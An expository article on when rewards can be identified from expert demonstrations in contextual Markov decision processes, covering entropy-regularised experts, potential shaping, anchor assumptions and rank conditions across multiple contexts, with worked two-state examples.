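# Identifiability of rewards from expert demonstrations in contextual Markov decision processes

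## Background: contextual decision problems, expert data and identifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent pursues that reward. Imitation learning is a related task that learns a policy, or rule for acting, from expert behaviour without access to the reward. Both use records of competent decisions, such as physicians' treatment choices or expert drivers' actions in traffic (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). Both also face the question of how much can be inferred from such records, which is older than machine learning. In 1964, Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

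Imitating an expert and inferring the expert's reward are often confused because the second can serve the first. *Behaviour cloning* imitates the expert by fitting a map from states to the expert's actions with supervised learning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the other main route to imitation, which first infers a surrogate reward that makes the expert's policy optimal and then maximises that reward. A wrong reward does no harm in imitation if it leads to the right behaviour. It does matter when the aim is to understand someone's motives, as Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, or to predict what the person will do once the environment changes, which is the use Cao and colleagues have in mind.

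### Decision problems with a context

A Markov decision process consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards t steps ahead count for γ^t as much as immediate ones, and the value of a policy is

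v(π) = (1−γ) · E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ].

The factor (1−γ) only sets the scale: a reward of 1 at every step then has value 1.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual MDP as a function that maps each context to a Markov decision process, with the same states and actions throughout. One of its examples is blood sugar in diabetes patients, which behaves differently depending on age and gender, both fixed during the measurements. Including age in the state of a single large process would split that process into disconnected pieces, since no patient moves between age groups' states during an episode. Hallak and colleagues argue that this makes the model unnecessarily large and weakens its ability to generalise.

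They let the environment choose contexts arbitrarily. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, instead put a probability distribution ρ over contexts, which most of what follows requires. Each episode starts by drawing a context x from ρ and an initial state s from ν(s|x). The context then stays fixed for the whole episode, and the reward r(s,a,x), the dynamics P(s'|s,a,x) and the policy π(a|s,x) may all depend on it. Contexts in the expert data follow the distribution ρ_e, and those the learner will face at deployment follow ρ_o.

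*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of why the context matters. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for patients with high blood pressure. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always prescribe the best treatment, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An analyst who applies standard inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors act suboptimally. The data are equally consistent with every doctor prescribing correctly based on a variable missing from the dataset.

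Benac and colleagues choose the second reading because they trust the doctors more than the data collection, which they acknowledge is a prior belief. They also distinguish the problem from partial observability, where the doctor cannot see the trait either. Swamy and colleagues (2022) likewise assume that the context stays fixed through the episode and that the expert sees it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this setting as a special case of a model whose hidden variables may also change during the episode.

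### Two kinds of expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest is that the expert is exactly optimal. Let Q(s,a,x) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal expert takes only actions with the highest Q, and may take just one action in each state, since some deterministic policy always attains the maximum. The behaviour then shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others.

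The entropy-regularised expert is more informative. This expert maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t,x) + λ H(π(·|s_t,x)) ) ],

where H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a) is the entropy of the choice, zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The weight λ > 0 sets how much spread is worth in units of reward. The solution is a softmax:

π(a|s,x) = exp(Q_λ(s,a,x)/λ) / Σ_a' exp(Q_λ(s,a',x)/λ),

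with Q_λ(s,a,x) = r(s,a,x) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,x) V_λ(s',x) and V_λ(s,x) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_λ(s,a,x)/λ).

The exponential comes from the expert's choice in a single state, where it picks probabilities p(a) to maximise Σ_a p(a) Q_λ(a) + λH(p). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q_λ(a) − λ log p(a) is the same for every action. Hence p(a) is proportional to exp(Q_λ(a)/λ), and substituting this into the objective gives the formula for V_λ.

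Suppose two treatments lead to the same next state and the doctor gives B three times as often as A. Then Q_λ(B) − Q_λ(A) = λ log 3. Since the future rewards are the same, the immediate reward of B exceeds that of A by λ log 3, or about 1.1 when λ = 1. We can therefore calculate the difference in reward from the choice frequencies if we know λ. The doctor's choices become closer to uniform as λ grows, while for λ near zero the doctor almost always chooses the best treatment.

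Econometricians derived the same formula from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models the agent does not value randomness, but each action carries a random bonus, drawn afresh each period, that the agent sees and the analyst does not. Kang proves that when the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the model gives exactly the same data as the entropy-regularised one with λ = 1. Behaviour that looks noisy may therefore have reasons that the analyst cannot see. A hidden context is another such reason, but it lasts for the whole episode.

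Neither expert is a realistic model of human psychology. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a mildly wrong discount factor or transition function can badly distort the inferred reward. The identifiability theorems assume that the model of the expert is correct, so their conclusions may not hold when it is wrong.

### Occupancy distributions

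Much of the theory works with a summary of behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. For a policy π and a context x, the occupancy distribution is

d(s,a|x) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a | x),

the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair. Many papers call it the stationary distribution. There is a concrete way to read it: if an episode stopped after each step with probability 1−γ, then d(s,a|x) would be the chance that the last pair was (s,a).

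Suppose γ = 1/2 and a patient arrives at a hospital, spends one step on the ward, then goes home and stays there. On arrival, the doctor gives A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, and both lead to the ward. Each later state has only one action. The arrival step has weight 1/2, which splits into 3/8 for A and 1/8 for B. The ward has weight (1/2)(1/2) = 1/4. Home has the combined weight of all steps from the third on, 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. The four weights add up to 1, but would add up to 2 without the factor (1−γ).

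In a known context x, a policy's value is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, Σ_{s,a} d(s,a|x) r(s,a,x). Averaging this over x with weights ρ_o(x) gives the value at deployment. If each step on the ward earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0, the policy above has value 1/4.

Within a known context the summary also loses nothing about the policy at the states it visits. Since the policy uses the same probabilities whenever it reaches s, each term of the sum contains the factor π(a|s,x). Pulling it out gives d(s,a|x) = π(a|s,x) · d(s|x), where d(s|x) is the sum of d(s,a|x) over actions. Dividing,

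π(a|s,x) = d(s,a|x) / Σ_a' d(s,a'|x).

On arrival this is (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4, as expected. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a 2008 theorem by Syed and colleagues that no other policy has this occupancy when the dynamics and starting distribution are fixed.

*How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) calls the relation between policies and occupancies bijective, but an occupancy determines the policy only at states the policy reaches. At other states the quotient is 0/0, and the version of the result that *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes from Puterman's textbook leaves the policy arbitrary there. For example, if only B can send a patient to intensive care and the doctor always gives A, the data don't show what the doctor would do in intensive care. An entropy-regularised expert gives every action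 positive probability, so the occupancy determines its policy at every state that some sequence of actions can reach.

Now drop the context labels and pool the episodes. What remains is the marginal occupancy distribution,

d_ρ(s,a) = Σ_x ρ(x) d(s,a|x),

with ρ = ρ_e for the expert data and ρ = ρ_o at deployment. The division still goes through, but it returns a blend of the policies for the separate contexts, each weighted by ρ(x) d(s|x). Put the blood-pressure example into a single state that patients never leave. The marginal occupancy is 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B, and so is the blended policy, although no doctor in the example ever randomises. An entropy-regularised doctor who ignores blood pressure, and for whom B is worth λ log 3 more than A, would produce the same two numbers.

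### What it means to identify something

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the definition that statisticians use for parameters, in which θ is identifiable if different values of θ always produce different distributions of the data. It then extends the idea to quantities other than parameters, which matters here because a policy or a reward is only one part of a model.

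Let a model m specify the reward, the dynamics, the context distribution ρ_e and the expert's policy π_e, with π_e optimal in whichever of the two senses applies. Let D(m) be the distribution of the data that m produces, and let 𝓜 be the set of models one is willing to consider. A quantity q is identifiable if, for all m and m' in 𝓜,

D(m) = D(m') implies q(m) = q(m').

Identifiability does not depend on sample size. Cao and colleagues note that if an expert visits every state infinitely often, the observed frequency of each action converges to the policy, so they treat the policy as known and ask what can be inferred from it. When identifiability fails, neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will help. Restricting the set 𝓜 can help, because knowing the dynamics, or knowing that the reward does not depend on the context, removes models and can make q identifiable. Proofs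 usually give either a formula that computes q from the data, like the division above, or a pair of models with the same data and different q.

This definition is too strict for rewards, because adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines identifiability up to an equivalence between rewards. Strong identifiability requires the reward of every state-action pair to be determined up to one common constant. Weak identifiability requires only that the total rewards of trajectories from the same starting state be determined up to a constant. Even in a single known context, strong identifiability can fail, because potential shaping changes the reward by more than a constant without changing optimal behaviour.

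The policy can be identifiable when the reward is not. Suppose each patient needs a single decision, treatment B has reward 0, and treatment A has an unknown reward of either 1 or 5. An exactly optimal doctor prescribes A in both cases, so the data determine the policy but not whether A's reward is 1 or 5. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

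The optimal policy may not be unique. Under a constant reward, for example, every policy is optimal, so the expert could follow any of them. One can avoid this ambiguity by asking whether the data identify π_e, the policy the expert actually used. Imitation does not require identifying π_e, however. The learner only needs one policy that is optimal at deployment under every model that fits the data, and such a policy can exist even when π_e remains ambiguous.

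Which of these targets can be identified depends on the data. The richest data considered here are trajectories with their contexts, (x, s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …). Removing x leaves trajectories without contexts, whose distribution is a mixture over x with weights ρ_e(x). Keeping only discounted frequencies, without recording which steps belonged to the same episode, leaves the marginal occupancy. Each kind of data can be computed from the one before, and a lemma by Skalse and Abate shows that data computed from other data can never be less ambiguous about the reward. The same reasoning applies to policies. Both kinds of trajectories therefore identify any target that the marginal occupancy identifies, and if trajectories with contexts fail to identify a target, so do the other two kinds of data.

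Marginal occupancy does not determine the distribution of trajectories. Suppose patients return to the clinic many times. One doctor gives A at every visit to half of them and B at every visit to the rest, based on a trait missing from the files. Another doctor tosses a coin at each visit. The marginal occupancy is one half for each treatment in both cases, but data from two consecutive visits are enough to tell the doctors apart. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume expert data in the form of trajectories without contexts, yet they define their ambiguity set, the deterministic policies that match the expert, by marginal occupancy alone. A negative result about that set therefore does not by itself establish a negative result about the trajectories.

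Besides the form of the data and the kind of expert, the answers depend on four things about the context. The first is whether the data include it. The second is whether the reward depends on it, as when patients differ in how much they mind a side effect. The third is whether the dynamics depend on it, as when the same drug works faster in younger patients. The fourth is whether its distribution shifts between the expert and the learner, as when the expert's patients had low blood pressure a quarter of the time but the learner's will have it more than half the time.

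## Different rewards with the same optimal policy in one context

Within one recorded context, a contextual MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process, and r(s,a,x) and P(s'|s,a,x) shorten to r(s,a) and P(s'|s,a). Even an observer who knows the dynamics, γ and λ, and has watched the expert long enough to know the policy exactly, cannot work out the reward.

### What an exactly optimal expert reveals

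If an exactly optimal expert takes action a in state s, then Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,b) for every alternative b. The observer learns only inequalities of this kind. A constant reward satisfies all of them with equality, so it fits any behaviour. A reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action also fits, whatever reward the expert was actually optimising. As Cao and colleagues recount, Russell had observed by 1998 that the problem is ill-posed. In 2000, Ng and Russell proposed using linear programming to choose the compatible reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives. This method produces a single reward, but the analyst has to supply the preference for sharp separation because nothing in the data favours it.

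Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, restate a convenient description of all the compatible rewards. A policy is optimal in every state exactly when

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') + A(s,a)

for some function V of the state and some A that is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or negative for the others. V is then the optimal value function, and −A(s,a) is the loss from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. With n states, k actions and a deterministic expert, V contributes n free numbers and A another n(k−1). That makes nk, as many as the reward has entries. The inequalities confine the reward to a region but do not fix any single entry.

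An expert who takes every optimal action at least some of the time reveals slightly more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that any action such an expert never takes must be strictly worse. If the expert always takes the same action, the reward therefore cannot be constant, but how much worse the other actions are remains unknown. The paper also considers trajectories, which cover only the states the expert visits. The reward in other states is almost unconstrained, provided it does not make a detour worthwhile.

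### The rewards behind an entropy-regularised policy

An entropy-regularised expert takes worse actions less often, and the frequencies show how much worse they are. This removes the freedom in A but leaves the freedom in V. Let π(a|s) be positive for every state and action, and let v assign any number v(s) to each state. In their Theorem 1, Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward has π as its optimal policy and v as its regularised value function:

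r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s').

To see why, try v as the value function for this reward. The terms in next-state values cancel, leaving

Q_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

Since the probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1, λ log Σ_a exp(Q_λ(s,a)/λ) equals v(s). So v satisfies the equation that defines V_λ, and the softmax formula gives π.

It remains to check that the equation has no other solution. Suppose V also solves it, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting gives

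exp g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) g(s') ).

The right-hand side is an average of terms that are at most exp(γ max g). At the state where g is largest, this gives max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive because γ < 1. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

The formula also covers every reward that produces π. For any such reward, the softmax gives λ log π(a|s) = Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s). Writing out Q_λ and rearranging gives the formula with v = V_λ.

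A reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k−1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n free values v(s), one for each state. Raising every v(s) by c is harmless because it only adds (1−γ)c to every reward. The other n−1 degrees of freedom change the reward by more than a constant.

Econometricians reached this conclusion earlier. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that if two rewards in a dynamic discrete choice model give the same choice probabilities under the same dynamics and discount factor, they differ only by a term built from a function of the state.

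That term is potential shaping with φ = −v, averaged over next states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γφ(s') − φ(s) to a reward preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process, whatever its dynamics. In the discounted sum over an episode, each γφ(s') cancels the −φ of the following step, leaving only −φ of the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

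Ng, Harada and Russell let the reward depend on the next state, so their shaping term adjusts when an action leads to a different state. In Theorem 1 the reward depends only on s and a, so the shaping term contains an average over next states under the original dynamics. If the dynamics change and r(s,a) stays the same, the shaping terms may no longer cancel.

### Two states, two rewards

In an example with two states and two actions, "stay" keeps the expert in the current state and "move" takes it to the other, both with certainty. Suppose γ = 0.5, λ = 1, and the expert chooses each action half the time in both states. Then log π(a|s) = −log 2 ≈ −0.69 for every state and action. The formula gives a constant reward when v = (0,0) and a reward that varies across states and actions when v = (2,0).

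| State | Action | Flat reward, v = (0,0) | Uneven reward, v = (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | −0.69 | −0.69 + 2 − 1 = 0.31 |
| 1 | move | −0.69 | −0.69 + 2 − 0 = 1.31 |
| 2 | stay | −0.69 | −0.69 + 0 − 0 = −0.69 |
| 2 | move | −0.69 | −0.69 + 0 − 1 = −1.69 |

Under the flat reward, the expert has no reason to prefer either action. Under the uneven reward, moving out of state 1 gives 1 more reward than staying, but it leads to a state whose value is 2 lower. Discounting halves that loss to 1, which cancels the gain. In state 2 the signs are reversed, and the amounts cancel again. Both experts therefore choose each action with equal probability, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish them.

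Now suppose that "move" fails in state 1. The expert can still choose it and receive r(1,move), but both actions now leave the expert in state 1, so only their immediate rewards affect the choice. Under the flat reward, the expert chooses "move" with probability 0.50. Under the uneven reward, the reward for "move" is 1 higher than for the other action, so the expert chooses it with probability e/(1+e), or about 0.73.

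In state 1 after the failure, "move" has an advantage of γ(v(1) − v(2)), which can be any number depending on the choice of v. So for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reward fits the original data perfectly and predicts "move" in state 1 with that probability. The predictions also differ in state 2, although nothing there has changed. The flat reward still gives "move" a probability of 0.50, but the uneven one gives about 0.60 because state 1 has become more valuable.

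The problem remains even if the reward can depend on the next state. If the uneven reward kept its shaping term in that form, a failed move would earn the same reward as staying, and both rewards would predict 0.50. However, the expert never made a failed move in the original environment, so the data do not constrain the reward for one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that depends on the next state can have any expected value in the new environment and still fit the old behaviour.

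### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set with more than one member. Whether this is a problem depends on how the reward will be used, because the data still identify any answer that is the same for every reward in the set.

One such use is finding the best policy in the original environment. In the example, someone who starts in state 1 collects a total discounted reward of −1.39 under the flat reward, whether they always stay or always move. Under the uneven reward, the total is 0.61 for both policies. The difference between the two policies is therefore zero under either reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the difference in total discounted reward between any two policies is the same under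 all compatible rewards, as long as γ and the dynamics stay the same. One can calculate this difference by using log π(a|s) as if it were the reward, with λ = 1.

Their result also covers some changes to the expert's situation, such as removing an option. Suppose the expert can no longer choose "move" in state 1. The value of state 1 becomes −1.39 under the flat reward and 0.61 under the uneven one. Moving from state 2 is then worth −0.69 − 0.69 = −1.39 under the flat reward and −1.69 + 0.31, or about −1.39, under the uneven one. Staying in state 2 is also worth the same under both rewards, so the expert chooses "move" there with probability 0.38 in either case.

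So the data are enough to predict what this expert does when an action is removed, but not when the action remains available but stops working. In medicine, the first case corresponds to withdrawing a drug and the second to the drug losing its effect. The data also generally don't determine behaviour under a new discount factor. If the expert stopped caring about the future, the uneven reward would again imply choosing "move" in state 1 with probability 0.73.

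Extra knowledge about the reward can remove the ambiguity. Magnac and Thesmar assume that in every state the analyst knows the reward of one action, called the anchor. Let a_s be the anchor in state s and let its reward be 0. The formula in Theorem 1 then becomes

v(s) = γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a_s) v(s') − λ log π(a_s|s).

These are n linear equations in n unknowns, and they have a unique solution because γ < 1. Once the analyst has v, the formula gives every other reward. Van der Laan and colleagues note that an outside option, such as buying nothing, can be a reasonable anchor with an immediate reward of zero.

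Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation, not a restriction. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. In the two-state example, if the analyst sets the reward of "stay" to 0 in both states, the equations give v(1) = v(2) = 2 log 2 and every reward is 0, which is the flat reward plus a constant. If the expert's true reward is the uneven one, the model still reproduces the observed policy exactly, but it predicts 0.50 after "move" fails, when the correct figure is 0.73.

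Kang is right that an anchor excludes no behaviour, but Rawat and Rust's warning applies once the dynamics change. The anchor causes an error in the example because staying has different true rewards in the two states. If staying had the same unknown reward in both, setting it to 0 would only shift all rewards by a constant. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by fixing the average reward of a reference policy in each state. An analyst with separate data on rewards under that policy could estimate these averages instead of assuming them.

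One can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the uneven reward in the example, which has different values for staying and moving in the same state. More generally, two state-only rewards can fit the same policy only if their difference has the form v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') and does not vary with the action. In the example, staying and moving lead to different states, so v(1) must equal v(2), and the data determine the reward up to a constant. The assumption would not help if the actions did not affect where the expert goes next.

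More elaborate algorithms need such assumptions too. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from a learner's. Kang shows that even when training succeeds perfectly, the classifier recovers only log π(a|s), which the observer already knew. Turning this into a reward requires further conditions, including deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state. Observing the same reward under different dynamics can also help identify it, but this requires data from more than one context.

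### Acting on an average reward

Sometimes the learner must act in a new environment without any further knowledge. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods for doing this into three groups. Some choose an arbitrary compatible reward, which may not be the right one. Others guard against the worst compatible reward, but this can be too cautious and is hard to compute. The rest minimise the average loss over the compatible rewards, which is the approach Lazzati and Metelli develop.

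A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average. The learner can therefore average the rewards and then plan as usual. But v can be any function of the state, so the set of compatible rewards is unbounded and has no uniform average. The learner must first choose a bounded subset of these rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli show that the natural choice of letting every reward entry range from −1 to 1 favours some policies, because more of the rewards in that box are compatible with them. They instead bound the value of each state and the advantage of each action, Q_λ − V_λ, which gives equal weight to all policies whose action probabilities stay above a chosen minimum. With an entropy-regularised expert, v then ranges symmetrically around zero and averages to zero, so the average of the compatible rewards is λ log π(a|s), or log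 π(a|s) after rescaling. For a deterministic expert who is exactly optimal, the average after rescaling is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

In the two-state example the average is the flat reward, but this depends on the chosen bounds. If v(1) had ranged from 0 to 4 and v(2) from −2 to 2, the average would have been the uneven reward. The data support both choices equally well. Lazzati and Metelli use their uniform distribution only to choose a policy when nothing else is known, and do not claim that the true reward follows it. They also acknowledge that the equal weighting of policies, which motivates their bounds, may fail in the new environment.

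The average reward is also biased toward repeating the expert's actions. Log π(a|s) is, up to scale and a constant in each state, the reward of an expert who ignores the future. Planning with it rewards the learner for repeating the expert's actions, even if the expert chose them for where they led. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show this tendency on a ten-by-ten grid, with the direction of the movement actions reversed in the new environment. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions and resembled policies that match the expert's occupancy distribution as closely as the new grid allows. If the expert had moved "right" to reach a particular cell, repeating that action would now lead away from it.

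The method is safe in the original environment because any policy that is optimal under the average reward is also optimal under the true one. Its value in new environments is less clear. Lazzati and Metelli note that the 2017 work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had already found that log π(a|s) can lead to errors there. Their method currently works only for problems small enough to list every state and action, and their experiments illustrate it on small grids.

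### When the expert is not the assumed kind

All of these conclusions assume that the expert is optimal in the stated sense. Data from one context cannot test that assumption, because the formula in Theorem 1 gives a reward for every policy with positive probabilities, so even a beginner's behaviour is optimal for some reward. If doctors prescribe B three times as often as A out of habit, we would still infer a preference for B from the formula. The assumption that the expert is exactly optimal is equally hard to refute, because a constant reward makes any policy optimal.

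Rawat and Rust question why anyone would value the entropy of their own choices. An alternative model, the Boltzmann-rational expert, also chooses by a softmax, but over the ordinary Q, with no entropy bonus for later choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that this expert leaves the same kind of ambiguity in the reward, but the rewards inferred under the two models can differ.

Suppose "left" leads to a state with one action and "right" leads to a state with two interchangeable actions, and everything after the initial choice has reward 0. The expert goes left and right equally often. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, the two initial rewards must be equal. An entropy-regularised expert gains λ log 2 from the later choice, so the reward for going left must be γλ log 2 higher than the reward for going right. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the difference is about 0.35. The rewards inferred from the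 same data therefore depend on an assumption about the expert's psychology that the data do not test.

Not knowing λ is a smaller problem. Dividing the formula in Theorem 1 by λ shows that the data constrain only r/λ, with v/λ as the free function. If the analyst assumes λ = 1 when the true value is 2, every inferred reward difference is half its true size, apart from the ambiguity in v. This changes neither the ranking of policies nor, in the same environment, the predicted choices. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 and measure rewards in those units. The scale does matter if the analyst compares the inferred rewards with a known cost, such as an amount of money.

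An unknown γ is more serious, because γ determines how much of an action's appeal the analyst attributes to its consequences. Suppose treatment A has an unknown immediate reward, while treatment B gives no reward now and a known reward of 1 at the next step. There are no other rewards or choices, and an entropy-regularised doctor prescribes A and B equally often. The two treatments must then have equal discounted rewards, so A's immediate reward is γ. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.5 concludes that A is worse than a third treatment with an immediate reward of 0.7, while an analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that A is better, and both fit the doctor's choices perfectly. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can identify the discount factor under certain restrictions on the reward, provided that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

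How much error such mistakes cause depends on how one measures it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) characterises how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong, but it treats two rewards as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures degrees of error, using a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. The ordinary distance between rewards would be misleading, because doubling a reward moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Even by the paper's distance, the inferred reward is highly sensitive to mild errors in the model of the expert.

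## One reward observed under several known contexts

A driver usually has the same aims on dry and icy roads. If the records include the road condition, that condition is a known context x that changes the dynamics P(s'|s,a,x) but not the reward, so the reward can be written as r(s,a). Each context is then a separate environment in which the expert pursues the same reward. The discount factor may also differ between contexts. Most results for this setting assume an entropy-regularised expert and an analyst who knows λ, the discount factors, the dynamics and the expert's policy in each context.

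### Separating present reward from future value

In a single context, the analyst cannot tell whether the expert chooses an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to. If the action leads to a different state in a second context, its immediate reward stays the same and only the value of the resulting state changes.

The two-state example, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, shows how this helps. In the working context, where "move" succeeds, the flat reward and the uneven reward both explain why the expert chooses each action half the time. In the faulty context, "move" fails in state 1, and suppose the expert now chooses it there with probability 0.73. Only immediate rewards can explain this preference:

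r(1,move) − r(1,stay) = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

In the working context, the log odds of "move" in state 1 were 0. They equal the same difference in immediate reward plus γ(v(2) − v(1)), where v is the value function in that context. So 0 = 1 + 0.5(v(2) − v(1)), which gives v(1) − v(2) = 2. This determines the value function up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 then gives the uneven reward, also up to a constant. If the expert had chosen "move" half the time in the context where it fails, the same calculation would have given v(1) = v(2) and the flat reward.

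### The rank test

The general argument has the same form. For a context x, let P_x(a) be the matrix whose row s holds the next-state probabilities after action a in state s, and let M_x(a) = I − γ_x P_x(a). Theorem 1 then reads

r(·,a) = λ log π_x(a|·) + M_x(a) v_x for every action a.

Writing the same formula for a second context y and subtracting eliminates the unknown reward:

M_x(a) v_x − M_y(a) v_y = λ log π_y(a|·) − λ log π_x(a|·) for every action a.

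The right-hand side is known. With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values v_x and v_y. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w_x and w_y that satisfies

M_x(a) w_x = M_y(a) w_y for every action a.

Constant functions always satisfy this, with w_x = c/(1−γ_x) and w_y = c/(1−γ_y), because adding c to every reward does not change behaviour. Cao and colleagues call two contexts value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of w_x and w_y is constant. They prove that, for two such contexts, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant.

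This condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with a rank calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They stack the blocks [M_x(a), M_y(a)] for all actions into one matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The data identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1 (2|S| − 1 in the paper's notation). The rank is the number of independent equations. It cannot reach 2n, because the constant solution always exists, and if it is below 2n − 1, another solution changes the reward by more than a constant. Rolland and colleagues also prove that the two conditions are equivalent. The matrices M_x(a) and M_y(a) are invertible, so if w_x is constant then w_y must be too, and "value-distinguishing" means that the constants are the only solutions.

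For the two-state example, write u for the function in the working context and w for the one in the faulty context. The four equations are:

| State | Action | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 0.5 u(1) = 0.5 w(1) |
| 2 | stay | 0.5 u(2) = 0.5 w(2) |
| 1 | move | u(1) − 0.5 u(2) = 0.5 w(1) |
| 2 | move | u(2) − 0.5 u(1) = w(2) − 0.5 w(1) |

The first two equations give u = w. The third then gives u(1) = u(2), and the fourth follows from the first two. The first three equations are independent, so the rank is 3, which equals 2·2 − 1, and the reward is identifiable. If "move" works in both contexts, the third equation becomes u(1) − 0.5 u(2) = w(1) − 0.5 w(2), which also follows from the first two. The rank is then only 2, and the second context adds no information about the reward.

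The redundant fourth equation can be used to test whether one reward explains the expert's behaviour in both contexts. Given the policy in the working context and the probability of 0.73 in the faulty one, the reward must be the uneven one, and under that reward the expert chooses "move" in state 2 of the faulty context with probability 0.60. If the records show any other frequency, no shared reward explains the behaviour. This would refute the combined assumption that the expert is optimal and the reward context-free, without showing which part is wrong. The assumption of an optimal expert could never be refuted with data from a single context.

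Unrelated dynamics seem to pass the test easily. Rolland and colleagues drew random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions 100 times, and the rank was always the required 35. Each draw has 90 equations, which leaves 55 to check the assumptions. A pair of 100-cell gridworlds (grids that an agent walks across) also passed, although they differed only in how often a random step replaced the chosen one.

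### Discount factors, state-only rewards and deadlines

Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently. With the same dynamics P(a) in both contexts, the equations for w_x and w_y rearrange to

w_x − w_y = P(a)(γ_x w_x − γ_y w_y) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of γ_x w_x − γ_y w_y at the next state must be the same for every action. If only constant functions have that property, then w_x and w_y are constant and the reward is identifiable. Rolland and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary. They express it as a requirement that the matrix formed by stacking the differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others has rank n − 1. The condition holds in the two-state example because staying and moving lead to different states.

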